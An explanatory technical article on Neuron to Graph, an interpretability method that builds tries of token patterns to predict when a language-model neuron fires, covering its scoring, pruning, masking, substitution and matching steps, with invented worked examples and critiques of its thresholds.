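# Predicting language-model neuron activations with graphs of token patterns

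## What the graphs are meant to predict

Neuron to Graph (N2G) is a method for describing when a single component of a language model becomes active. It builds a graph of short token patterns from texts that strongly activate the component. Anyone can then run the graph over new text to predict where the component will be active. Foote, Nanda and colleagues introduced the method in a workshop paper, *N2G*, in April 2023 and followed it in May with a longer paper, *Neuron to Graph*. Their work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field of AI research that studies what the parts of a neural network compute.

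### Neurons and their top texts

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "Trending" may be split into "Trend" and "ing". In each of the model's layers, an attention step moves information between tokens, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) handles the information at each token separately. The MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A neuron is one element of the list of numbers between those two multiplications, and its value at each token is called its activation. In models that generate text, the activation on a token depends only on that token and the ones before it.

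To find out what a neuron does, researchers usually run the model over a large body of text, collect the passages where the neuron's activation was highest, and look for something they have in common. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, did this for 660 neurons. A human evaluator spent a minute or two on each neuron, typically looking at 20 snippets, and marked it interpretable if a single rule covered at least 80% of its strongest activations. In a less structured search, they also found a neuron that responds to text in base64 (the scrambled-looking code found in some web addresses) and another that responds to numbers only when they count people.

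A pattern in a neuron's top texts may reflect the collection they came from more than the neuron. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* with neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an older language model from Google. The neuron's top sentences from a set of 164,246 questions on the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia opened with a date and described an event. Those from a sample of novels described people pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of pockets and cases. Each list on its own would have supported a confident explanation of the neuron, but each explanation would have been different.

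Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets, so neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists for neurons, 82% of those for random directions in the same space, and 14% of the lists of sentences drawn at random. Geometry is probably part of the reason. Each dataset fills its own region of the model's internal space, and sentences close together there tend to be similar, so almost any direction through a dataset ends in a cluster of similar sentences. The "neurons" in this study were coordinates of BERT's final sentence embedding, not elements of an MLP, so the percentages may not hold for MLP neurons. The researchers' advice to test a hypothesis on several datasets applies to any component that people explain from the texts that activate it most.

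Top texts also don't show how a neuron behaves on text that activates it weakly or not at all. In a caveat added after publication, Elhage and colleagues wrote that they had become more pessimistic about their own measure, because it only tests whether a neuron has one meaning when it activates strongly. Their evaluators also didn't see counterexamples, which are passages that contain the supposed pattern but leave the neuron inactive, unless one happened to be in the same snippet.

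An explanation that predicts when a neuron will be active can be tested against the neuron's actual activity, unlike an impression. For example, the explanation "questions about songs" predicts that neuron 221 will be inactive on Wikipedia sentences about football stadiums, but it was active on them.

### Scoring a prediction

Given a new text, such an explanation must predict which tokens the neuron fires on. Foote and colleagues divide each activation by the largest one recorded for that neuron anywhere in the training data, and they count the neuron as firing on a token if this normalised activation is above 0.5. A token at 0.48 therefore counts as not firing, the same as a token at zero. The predictions are made from the text alone and then scored against the real activations.

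Two ratios do the marking:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correctly predicted firings}}{\text{all predicted firings}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correctly predicted firings}}{\text{all real firings}}$$

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens and the neuron fires on 10 of them. An explanation predicts 12 firings, and 6 of those are real. Its precision is 6/12, or 0.50, and its recall is 6/10, or 0.60. The F1 score combines the two as a harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

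$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.50 \times 0.60}{0.50 + 0.60} \approx 0.55$$

Accuracy, the share of all tokens marked correctly, would be useless here. The explanation made 10 mistakes on 1,000 tokens (6 false alarms and 4 misses), so its accuracy was 99%. A rule that never predicts a firing would also make 10 mistakes and have the same accuracy. Real neurons typically fire on a small share of tokens, so Foote and colleagues report scores for the firing tokens separately.

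Precision and recall are both needed because a wrong explanation can score perfectly on one of them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a toy example of a neuron that is active only on pictures of pets. Its six pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "animal" covers all three pets but also the three other animals, so it has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. "Dog" covers only pets but leaves out the cat, so it has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67. The correct explanation, "pet", scores 1 on both, which ties it with "animal" on recall and with "dog" on precision. F1 separates all three, at 0.67 for "animal", 0.80 for "dog" and 1 for "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues also put 18 measures through two sanity checks, one for explanations that are too narrow and one for those that are too broad, and F1 was among the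 five that passed.

They also show that checking whether an explanation fits a neuron's most activating inputs measures only recall. A person who skims 20 top snippets for a theme is in effect making this check, which can't rule out explanations that are too broad.

### Neurons or latents

Many neurons in language models have no single meaning. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a model represents more features of text than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons.

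A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the activations of a layer from a long list of candidate directions, using only a few at a time. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of neuron activations on one token, the autoencoder approximates it as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a fixed direction, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how active direction $i$ is on this token. Training penalises both the error of the reconstruction and the total size of the $f_i$, which pushes most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues started from a layer of 512 neurons and trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 of these elements. They called them features; another common name is latents. A latent gives a number for every token, just as a neuron does,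 so the prediction task carries over to it unchanged, and OpenAI went on to run N2G on latents in 2024. The word "unit" covers both.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a reason to keep studying neurons, even though latents had seemed likely to replace them as the thing to explain. They looked for circuits, small sets of units that carry a particular behaviour. Their main test was grammatical agreement, such as whether the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The parents". To check a circuit, they fixed every unit outside it at its average activation and measured how much of the difference in probability remained. They then fixed the circuit's own units instead, to see whether the difference disappeared. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, about 200 MLP neurons came close to a perfect result on both checks,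 so a circuit made of neurons can be about as small as one made of sparse autoencoder latents for the same model.

Earlier comparisons had favoured latents, and Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to two choices. Previous work had taken its "neurons" from the output of the MLP, after the second matrix has mixed them together. Taking them before that step made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each neuron's contribution closed the rest of the gap. The results show that a behaviour needs few neurons, mostly on one family of template sentences, but not that each of those neurons has a simple trigger. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to read through, and they ask for better automatic descriptions. Something like N2G is therefore still needed for both neurons and latents.

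### Explanations in prose

The main alternative to a graph is a sentence describing what a neuron responds to. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) established this approach, which uses three models. The subject model contains the neurons to be explained. The explainer receives some of a neuron's top texts along with the activations, and writes a short description. The simulator receives only the description and a text, and predicts the activation on each token. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. OpenAI used GPT-4 as explainer and simulator for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, and over 1,000 of the explanations scored at least 0.8.

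Even those look weaker when treated as predictions of firing. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, took 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations in this top group and found a mean precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. The simulation score can miss false alarms, because it rests on ten texts, five of them top texts and five random ones. Take a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation predicts is wrong, but "2001" is so rare in random text that the score will probably never register it. (These figures are not comparable with N2G's: Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as a firing, and they wrote test sentences for the purpose with the help of GPT-3.5.)

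In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) report that scoring by simulation is still the most widespread automated approach. They point out that the simulator is itself an opaque model, so a high score may partly reflect its skill at guessing. A graph avoids this problem because checking a text against stored tokens is mechanical. Foote and colleagues add that with graphs, simple matching is enough to find every neuron that responds to a given word or to compare two neurons, whereas prose descriptions have to be searched by meaning. However, a graph of exact tokens can't name a whole category in two words, as prose can.

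### The test model

Foote and colleagues tried N2G on a six-layer model with 3,072 neurons per layer, 18,432 in all, trained on a large public text collection called the Pile. The top texts came from Neuroscope, a website where co-author Neel Nanda published the 20 passages, each 1,024 tokens long, that most activate each neuron in a range of models. *DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023), which describes a tool that displays N2G graphs next to Neuroscope's texts, reports that the search for these passages covered 2 billion tokens for models trained on the Pile.

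N2G builds a graph from half of a neuron's top 20 passages, and the graph is tested on the other half. A graph that does well has predicted firings in passages it never saw, which is stronger evidence than a reader's impression. But because the test passages come from the same dataset and the same top 20, this is a much easier test than moving from Quora to Wikipedia, and it includes no text in which the neuron is only weakly active.

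The model was gentle too. Its MLP layers use an activation function called SoLU, short for softmax linear unit, which Elhage and colleagues designed to make neurons easier to interpret:

$$\text{SoLU}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} \times \text{softmax}(\mathbf{x})$$

Softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to one, with the largest numbers getting most of the total. SoLU multiplies each neuron's value by its share, so strongly active neurons suppress weak ones. For example, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature spread over four neurons as (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter in each, so the model does better if it gives a feature its own neuron. With SoLU, the proportion of neurons that looked interpretable at a quick reading rose from about 35% to about 60% in models of up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in a 64-layer model.

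Foote and colleagues call SoLU models an "ideal test-bed" and warn that the polysemantic neurons of ordinary models could make the graphs less complete. SoLU may also give N2G an advantage that they do not discuss, because N2G's tests use only passages with strong activations. Elhage and colleagues suspect that SoLU makes strong activations easier to interpret while other features remain hidden in the weak ones. Good scores on this model are best read as showing what the method can do under favourable conditions.

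N2G takes the texts that activate a neuron most strongly and cuts each one down to the shortest stretch that still activates the neuron. It then finds which tokens in that stretch matter, tries likely substitutes for them, and stores the patterns that activate the neuron in a tree that can be matched against new text.

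## Cutting each text down to the tokens that matter

Most of a 1,024-token passage may be irrelevant to a neuron's activation. To remove the irrelevant tokens, N2G prunes the passage, then measures the importance of each remaining token.

### Pruning

The token with the highest activation in the passage is the pivot token. Everything after it can go at once, since later tokens can't affect its activation. N2G also removes everything before the pivot, runs the model on the pivot alone, and compares the activation with the original. If less than half is left, it puts back the token just before the pivot and runs the model again. It keeps adding tokens on the left until

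$$\frac{a(x_s \dots x_e)}{a(x_1 \dots x_e)} \ge 0.5$$

where $x_e$ is the pivot, $x_s$ is the first token of the shortened text, and $a$ is the activation on the pivot. (OpenAI later modified this step for latents.)

Take an invented neuron that fires on "bank" when the word means the side of a river. One of its top texts is "After the storm, the river's muddy bank collapsed", with these activations:

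| After | the | storm | , | the | river | 's | muddy | bank | collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 0.8 |

The pivot is "bank", at 5.0, so the shortened text has to reach 2.5.

| Shortened text | Activation on "bank" | Share of original |
|---|---|---|
| bank | 0.6 | 12% |
| muddy bank | 1.5 | 30% |
| 's muddy bank | 1.6 | 32% |
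| river's muddy bank | 4.2 | 84% |

Pruning stops at "river's muddy bank", the shortest stretch ending at the pivot that passes the test. Some tokens in that stretch still have little effect on the neuron's activation, such as "'s", which pruning had to include to reach "river" because it can't skip tokens.

### Measuring importance

N2G now replaces each remaining context token in turn with a special padding token and measures the activation on the pivot again. In the workshop paper, Foote and colleagues define the importance of token $k$ as the share of the activation that disappears:

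$$I_k = 1 - \frac{a_{\text{masked}}}{a_{\text{original}}}$$

The original activation here is the activation in the pruned text, which is 4.2 in the example. N2G keeps tokens whose importance is above a threshold, which the workshop paper sets at 0.75, and replaces the others with wildcards that match any token.

| Masked token | Activation on "bank" | Importance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | 0.8 | 0.81 | kept |
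| 's | 3.9 | 0.07 | wildcard |
| muddy | 2.9 | 0.31 | wildcard |

The finished pattern is "river", any token, any token, "bank".

A token can be important even if the neuron isn't active on it. Foote and colleagues show a graph in which the word "out" must appear. Many different tokens can come before it, and the neuron fires on either of two tokens after it, but not on "out" itself. A list of the tokens that activate the neuron most would omit the one word that all its patterns share.

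The workshop version calculates importance for every pair of tokens, because the neuron may fire on more than one token in the same text. This takes no extra runs of the model. A single run with "river" masked gives new activations for "'s", "muddy" and "bank".

Anyone who writes their own version of N2G should take the formula from the workshop paper. Equation 3 in the longer paper, by Foote and colleagues, has the ratio upside down, with the original activation divided by the masked one. If masking a token cuts the activation from 4 to 1, the token's importance should be

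$$1 - \frac{1}{4} = 0.75$$

but the printed equation gives

$$1 - \frac{4}{1} = -3$$

The text around the equation correctly describes the measure, in which a large fall in activation means that the token provides necessary context. A program that followed the equation literally would give every necessary token a negative score, and it would divide by zero whenever masking reduced the activation to zero. Only tokens whose masking more than quadrupled the activation would score above 0.75, and those are tokens that suppress the neuron. The correct formula gives such tokens a negative importance, so they become wildcards.

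### How much context a neuron needs

The number of tokens that pruning keeps depends a lot on the layer. Foote and colleagues tracked a neuron's activation on the pivot as they gradually removed the text before it. They call the resulting curve an activation trajectory and averaged the curves of 100 neurons in each layer of their six-layer model. The average curve is steep in the early layers, where the last few tokens account for most of the activation. It is shallower in later layers, whose neurons need much more context on average.

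The averages fall smoothly, but a typical neuron's activation jumps when a particular token enters or leaves the text. Averaging many neurons that jump at different distances from the pivot should give a smooth curve, so the smoothness is not evidence that each token contributes a little.

These jumps make pruning less sensitive to the choice of cutoff. The invented neuron goes from 32% to 84% of its original activation when "river" is added, so any cutoff between those two figures gives the same shortened text. If a neuron's activation climbed gradually, the exact cutoff would determine where to cut the text.

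The longer paper's example of such jumps is a neuron in layer 4, the second-to-last layer. Its trajectories for different texts start out the same, over the five tokens that make up "category: reptiles", which are important and appear in the neuron's graph. The neuron also depends on the token "idae", which can come much earlier in the text, as in "Gekkonidae", a family of geckos. The activation jumps where "idae" occurs, at a distance from the pivot that varies from text to text.

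Importance spikes at the same places. This is a useful check because the two measurements change the text differently. A trajectory comes from deleting everything before a certain point, while importance comes from masking one token and leaving the rest. If the spikes were just a side effect of deletion or masking, there would be little reason to expect both at "idae". However, this is one neuron, picked as an illustration.

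The stored patterns have one wildcard for each token between the important ones, so a different distance requires a different pattern. Foote and colleagues say the graph captures the key information while leaving out the varying distance, but this is true only of the drawing, which omits the wildcards.

### What the thresholds do

Both thresholds came from trial and error. Foote and colleagues write that an importance threshold of 0.75 "worked well", and the longer paper cites "empirical guidance" for the 50% threshold used in pruning. Neither paper gives results for other values, but the example shows what those values would change.

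If pruning required only a quarter of the original activation, it would stop at "muddy bank", which has 30%, and drop "river" before N2G could measure that word's importance. If masking "muddy" then took the activation from 1.5 to 0.7, the importance of "muddy" would be 0.53, and the pattern would be any token followed by "bank". The graph would then predict a firing on "savings bank". If pruning required 90%, it would continue past "river" and include words such as "storm", which might then end up in the pattern. Longer patterns with more exact tokens produce fewer false alarms but miss more real firings.

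Raising the importance threshold has the opposite effect, leaving fewer exact tokens. At 0.9, "river" would become a wildcard and the pattern would again match any "bank". At 0.3, N2G would keep "muddy", so the pattern would not match "river's grassy bank".

The two published values also leave a gap between them and the definition of firing. Suppose 5.0 is the highest activation ever recorded for the neuron, so that it counts as firing above 2.5. If masking some token lowered "bank" from 4.2 to 2.0, the neuron would no longer be firing. But the token's importance would be only 0.52, so N2G would turn it into a wildcard and go on predicting a firing without it. In general, if the pruned text has a normalised activation of $n$, masking a token stops the neuron from firing once its importance reaches

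$$I = 1 - \frac{0.5}{n}$$

In the example, $n$ is 0.84 and the limit is about 0.40, so the neuron needs every token with an importance between 0.40 and 0.75 in order to fire, but the pattern ignores those tokens. Foote and colleagues observe that their graphs may over-generalise in later layers, and this gap could be part of the reason, although they didn't test it. The gap is easy to detect because N2G has already measured the masked activations. A wildcard is suspect if masking its token took the neuron below the firing level.

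Pruning has a similar problem because it compares the pivot's activation in the shortened text with its activation in the full passage, not with the neuron's maximum. If the pivot's normalised activation is 0.9 in the full passage, a shortened text where it is 0.46 passes the test, even though 0.46 is too low to count as a firing.

### Tokens that can replace each other

Masking one token at a time works well when the neuron needs several tokens together, since masking any one of them lowers the activation. It fails when two tokens can each activate the neuron alone. Masking either one changes little because the other is still there, so both look unimportant.

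Pruning prevents the simplest version of this mistake. If either "river" or "muddy" were enough to make the neuron fire on "bank", pruning would stop at "muddy bank" and never reach "river". That pattern would be correct, but the graph would lack "river" as an alternative unless it appeared in a pattern from another of the neuron's texts.

Pruning can keep unnecessary tokens when a third token that matters lies further back. For example, a different neuron might fire on "bank" if the text contains "flooded" and also some word for running water. If one of its texts includes "flooded river and stream bank", pruning has to go back as far as "flooded", so the shortened text keeps both "river" and "stream", although either would be enough.

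| Masked | Activation on "bank" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 4.4 | |
| flooded | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| river | 4.2 | 0.05 |
| and | 4.3 | 0.02 |
| stream | 4.1 | 0.07 |
| "river", "and" and "stream" together | 0.6 | 0.86 |

N2G would store "flooded", three wildcards and "bank". That pattern also matches "flooded branch of the bank", where the neuron would be silent.

Masking all the wildcards at once, as in the last row of the table, reveals the error if the activation drops. This test amounts to a standard measure called sufficiency. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) applies it to text classifiers by keeping only the tokens that an explanation marks as important and measuring how much of the model's confidence is lost. The paper pairs it with comprehensiveness, which is the loss from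 removing the important tokens and keeping the rest. When these measures are applied to activations, the "flooded" pattern does well on comprehensiveness, since masking "flooded" lowers the activation of 4.4 by 3.4. It fails on sufficiency, since keeping only "flooded" and "bank" lowers the activation by 3.8, so checking only that the kept tokens matter would not reveal that the pattern is missing something.

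Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, prove an exact version of the problem. They score each part of a prompt by how much information it adds about the model's output once the rest of the prompt is known. If two parts are duplicates, both score zero. They consider this a strength, because repeating an instruction shouldn't make it look more important. But it conflicts with their own illustration, in which two people give a walker the same directions and the first person should get the credit for the walker's left turn. The formula would give neither person any credit. For N2G this would be a fault, because the pattern would lose the information.

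A better search has to mask tokens jointly. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) look for the smallest sets of inputs that alone can keep a model's output above a threshold. Their algorithm repeatedly masks the input that matters least, given those already masked, until every input is masked. It then restores inputs in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the output is back above the threshold. The restored inputs form one sufficient set. The algorithm masks that set and repeats the search on the remaining inputs until they can no longer bring the output up to the threshold.

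On the "flooded" text, with "bank" held fixed and a threshold of half the activation, the search would mask "and" first and then "river". Masking more would lose the activation, so it would return "flooded" and "stream". The pattern no longer matches the flooded branch. It also doesn't include "river", because the sets can't overlap and both alternatives need "flooded". Carter and colleagues show that the algorithm finds all the alternatives when they share no tokens.

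They also warn against ending the masking as soon as the output falls below the threshold, because it may rise again as more inputs are masked. Pruning builds the text up instead, so stopping at the first success does give the shortest stretch. However, the next token to the left might push the activation back under half, and N2G would miss this unless it tested a few more tokens past the stopping point.

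Testing every combination of tokens would miss nothing, but the number of combinations doubles with each added token. The four context tokens in the "flooded" text have only 16 combinations, but ten tokens have 1,024, so longer inputs need a shortcut. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) handles inputs of about 1,000 tokens by masking carefully chosen combinations and working out which few interactions would explain the results. Its opening example is the review "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately give "never" and "fails" positive scores, although the two words make the sentence positive only in combination. On long inputs, SPEX reproduced the models' outputs up to 20% more faithfully than such methods. With the paper's settings, an input of 1,000 tokens takes tens of thousands of model runs, which would be feasible for a few important neurons but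 far too many for every neuron in a model.

### When the altered text is unlike normal text

Both steps feed the model text that it would rarely or never see in training. The importance formula assumes that the padding token represents missing information, but training a model only to predict the next token doesn't teach it to treat padding that way. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about models of the same general type as the one Foote and colleagues used. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues' own model, Steerling-8B, learns by filling in masked tokens, so a mask does represent missing information for that model.

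Hase and colleagues use a thought experiment to explain what goes wrong. A model is trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative, and each judgement is explained by replacing the word with a mask and measuring how the output changes. Every explanation depends on the model's output for the mask, but no training example taught the model what that output should be, so it comes largely from the model's design and random starting point. The measured change is real, but it doesn't show what the model learned about the word, even though people interpret it that way.

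Masking can overstate or understate a token's importance. Suppose masking "muddy" in "river's muddy bank" had lowered the activation to 0.7, for an importance of 0.83, but replacing it with "grassy", "steep" or "sandy" had left the activation near 4. The padding token would have caused the drop, and N2G would keep "muddy" unnecessarily. Or suppose masking "river" had left the activation at 3.5, but replacing it with "city" had lowered it to 0.4. N2G would then discard "river", even though it is the word the neuron responds to.

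N2G can partly make up for keeping a word it doesn't need, because its next step tries likely substitutes for the tokens it kept. For example, "grassy" may enter the graph as an alternative to "muddy". N2G doesn't try substitutes for wildcards, so it can't recover a word it discarded by mistake.

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens, including deleting them and hiding them from the attention step. Some disturbed the models less than others, but none worked as well as training the model on texts with missing tokens. That training lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, and it doesn't help someone who wants to explain a model as it is. A practical way to test the padding token is to put several ordinary words in the masked position instead and calculate the importance with each. If the importance differs a lot from the value calculated with the padding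 token, the padding token can't be trusted there. Filling all the wildcards with ordinary words at the same time also tests for tokens that can substitute for each other.

Shortening a text causes a different problem because it moves the pivot to the front, and some models process the first position very differently from the rest. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied unusually large values in the activations that models pass from layer to layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single direction accounts for 97% of the variation in these activations, but only 3% when the first position is excluded. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the share stays at 99.7% without the first position, so that position isn't always responsible. Delisle and Tan didn't test the SoLU model that Foote and colleagues used.

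Pruning begins with the pivot alone in that first position. If the activation on "bank" reached 3.0 there, pruning would stop immediately, and the pattern would match every "bank". If the position lowered the activation instead, pruning would keep more context than the neuron needs. One check is to put a few unrelated words in front of the shortened text and measure again. The activation should hardly change if "river's muddy bank" caused it, and should disappear if the position did.

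## Building the trie and predicting with it

Pruning and masking turn each text into a single pattern, such as "river", any token, any token, "bank". N2G works from only ten texts per neuron, so these patterns alone would cover few of the phrases that activate the neuron. N2G searches for more patterns by swapping words in the shortened texts. It stores all the patterns in a trie, a tree in which sequences that start the same way share a path.

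### Trying likely substitutes

Both N2G papers illustrate the method with a neuron in layer 1, the second layer of the test model. The neuron fires on "except" when one of several other words, such as "everyone", comes before it. Suppose there are 30 such words, all equally common. Ten texts would contain eight or nine of them on average, and patterns taken directly from those texts would match the next text only about 29% of the time:

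$$1 - \left(\frac{29}{30}\right)^{10} \approx 0.29$$

To find the missing words, N2G masks each important context token in turn, and a helper model predicts which words could fill the gap. Foote and colleagues call this step augmentation. In the workshop paper, the helper was BERT, which learned to fill in masked words during training. They switched to DistilBERT, a compact version that runs 60% faster, for the longer paper. Building graphs for all 18,432 neurons in the model took about 48 hours on one Tesla T4 graphics card, or around nine seconds per neuron.

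Here are some possible results for the "except" neuron, with invented activations:

| Shortened text | Normalised activation on "except" |
|---|---|
| everyone except (original) | 0.92 |
| nobody except | 0.81 |
| anything except | 0.64 |
| and except | 0.20 |

The helper has no information about the neuron, so some of its proposals will be useless. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024) describes the same difficulty in research on rewriting a text to change a model's prediction, where filling gaps with a ready-made model is convenient but the words often need filtering.

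In the longer paper, N2G runs each altered text through the model and keeps it if the neuron's activation on the pivot is at least half of what it was in the shortened original. The cutoff here is 0.46, so "nobody" and "anything" pass and "and" fails.

In the workshop paper, Foote and colleagues keep a substitute if BERT gives it a high enough probability. When they build the graph, they also check the neuron, and add a pattern only for tokens with a normalised activation above 0.5. BERT's probability would be a poor filter on its own, because "and" could be a likelier word than "nobody" and still fail to activate the neuron. Both versions test substitutes on the neuron, but on different scales. If the original text reached an activation of only 0.60, a substitute at 0.35 would pass in the longer version and fail in the workshop version.

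### What the helper model leaves out

One reason the longer paper gives for choosing DistilBERT is that it can use the words on both sides of a gap. But DistilBERT has little context to use, because N2G gives it the shortened text. For "everyone except", it receives only a gap followed by "except". It is likely to propose whatever commonly comes before "except", whether or not the original passage was about people. The workshop paper describes removing only the sentences after the pivot, which would leave BERT the rest of the pivot's sentence.

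Rare words are another gap in coverage. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey of attacks that fool language-processing models by changing a few words, reports that models of this kind seldom suggest rare tokens. This helps an attacker, because rare words look suspicious, but it is a weakness for N2G, because a neuron may respond to rare words, as does the one that depends on the ending of "Gekkonidae". Taking more candidates for each position would help, but each extra candidate requires another run of the subject model. *TIGTEC* (2023), which presents a method for rewriting texts to change a classifier's prediction, limits the number of candidates because implausible words can produce ungrammatical text and inaccurate predictions.

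The helper's training data matters too. According to *GREEK-BERT* (2020), the original BERT learned from English Wikipedia and a collection of books, and its vocabulary of roughly 30,000 word pieces came from the same texts. Some versions of BERT also convert all text to lower case. Foote and colleagues found neurons in their test model that respond to Dutch and Swedish phrases and to import statements in Go and Python code. A fill-in model trained on English probably gives few good suggestions for such text.

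A fill-in model can propose a word that reverses a sentence's meaning. *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (2023) gives the example "The movie was great". Once "great" is masked, the model has no access to its meaning and may propose "bad". This is a problem for paraphrasing, but N2G benefits from testing both words, because a neuron that also fires with "bad" is not responding to praise.

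N2G also changes only one token at a time. If a pattern has two important context tokens and each has five successful substitutes, N2G stores the original and the ten patterns with one change, but never tests the other 25 of the 36 possible combinations. In the longer version, it doesn't replace the pivot either, so a new firing token can enter the graph only through another text.

No published test shows how much augmentation improves the predictions. Foote and colleagues compared N2G with two simple lookup tables, but those also lack pruning and importance scores, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of augmentation. N2G used augmentation in every layer, so its lower recall in later layers shows only that ten texts and their substitutes are not enough there, although Foote and colleagues argue that the fall "demonstrates the value of augmentation". A direct test would build each graph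 with and without substitutes and score both on the same held-out passages. Augmentation may not be essential, because *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI's version of N2G was built without mentioning substitutes.

### Storing the patterns

N2G enters each pattern into the trie backwards. The firing token goes in the top layer, just below the root, and the token before it goes one layer down. N2G continues to the left, adding a node for each important token and a wildcard for each unimportant one. It finishes with an end node, which records the normalised activation on the firing token.

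Suppose another top text for the "except" neuron is "We invited all of them except Tom". Pruning shortens it to "all of them except", where the activation is 0.70. Only "all" is important, and none of its substitutes works. Together with the three successful texts from the table, this gives a small trie:

```
root
└── except
    ├── everyone ── end (0.92)
    ├── nobody ── end (0.81)
    ├── anything ── end (0.64)
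    └── [any] ── [any] ── all ── end (0.70)
```

Only "except" and "everyone" come from the real neuron. (A passage on searching graphs in the longer paper swaps the two, with "everyone" as the token that the neuron fires on. The figure captions in both papers have "except".)

Storing the patterns backwards makes the trie fast to use, because the search starts with the token whose activation is being predicted and stops after one step if that token is not in the top layer. The top layer of this trie contains only "except", so the search stops after one step for every other token.

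Augmentation can make a pattern much too broad at this stage. In the workshop version, the graph builder receives separate importance scores for each text, including the altered ones. Suppose masking "everyone" takes the activation from 0.92 to 0.14. The importance of "everyone" is then 0.85, above the threshold of 0.75, so it stays as an exact token. Now suppose BERT also proposes "anywhere", which gives an activation of 0.52. Masking "anywhere" produces the same text as masking "everyone", so the activation falls to 0.14 again. But this time the importance is only

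$$1 - \frac{0.14}{0.52} \approx 0.73$$

and N2G replaces "anywhere" with a wildcard. The new pattern matches every "except", whatever comes before it. A weak but acceptable substitute has removed the condition that the other patterns recorded.

The risk depends on the original token's importance, $I$. If a substitute keeps at least half of the activation, its importance is at least $2I - 1$, which is sure to exceed 0.75 only if $I$ is above 0.875. When $I$ is between 0.75 and 0.875, a substitute can pass the longer paper's test and still become a wildcard. Foote and colleagues don't discuss this, and it could be one reason some graphs over-generalise. A simple remedy would be to reuse the original text's importance scores for its altered copies.

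### Matching new text

To predict the neuron's activation on a token, N2G looks for that token in the top layer of the trie. If it isn't there, the prediction is zero. If it is, N2G moves one token to the left in the text and one layer down in the trie. It can continue through a node with that exact token, through a wildcard, or through both. Each end node it reaches completes a pattern, and N2G records the activation stored there. The search ends when no branch matches or the text runs out. A prediction above 0.5 counts as a firing.

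Three invented sentences show how this can turn out:

| Sentence | Predicted on "except" | Real activation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| She thanked nobody except her sister. | 0.81 | 0.77 | hit |
| The whole class except Maria passed. | 0 | 0.74 | miss |
| After all, we except veterans from the fee. | 0.70 | 0.12 | false alarm |

In the sentence about the sister, the token before "except" is "nobody", which has its own node followed by an end node. N2G also tries the wildcard branch, which matches "nobody" and "thanked" but then fails because the next token is "She" instead of "all".

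In the sentence about Maria, "class" has no node of its own, so only the wildcard branch applies. That branch matches "class" and "whole" but fails at "The", so no path in the trie matches the phrase, even though the neuron fires. Another text or a successful substitute could have added a node for "class".

In the sentence about veterans, "except" is a verb meaning "exempt", and the neuron barely activates. But the wildcards match "we" and the comma, and the token before them is "all". N2G never tested replacing "of" and "them" with other words.

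Adding texts to the trie could fix the miss but not the false alarm. N2G stores only patterns that activated the neuron and has no step for deleting one that proves wrong. If any match above 0.5 counts as a firing, new patterns can raise recall or add false alarms, but they can't remove existing false alarms.

### Where the two versions differ

The two papers describe slightly different tries, and their scores are not for exactly the same method.

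| | Workshop paper | Longer paper |
|---|---|---|
| Helper model | BERT | DistilBERT |
| Test for a substitute | probability, then a normalised activation above 0.5 | at least half the activation in the shortened original |
| Tokens in the top layer | every token with a normalised activation above 0.5 | the pivot of each text |
| Where a pattern ends | at the last important token | at the start of the shortened text |
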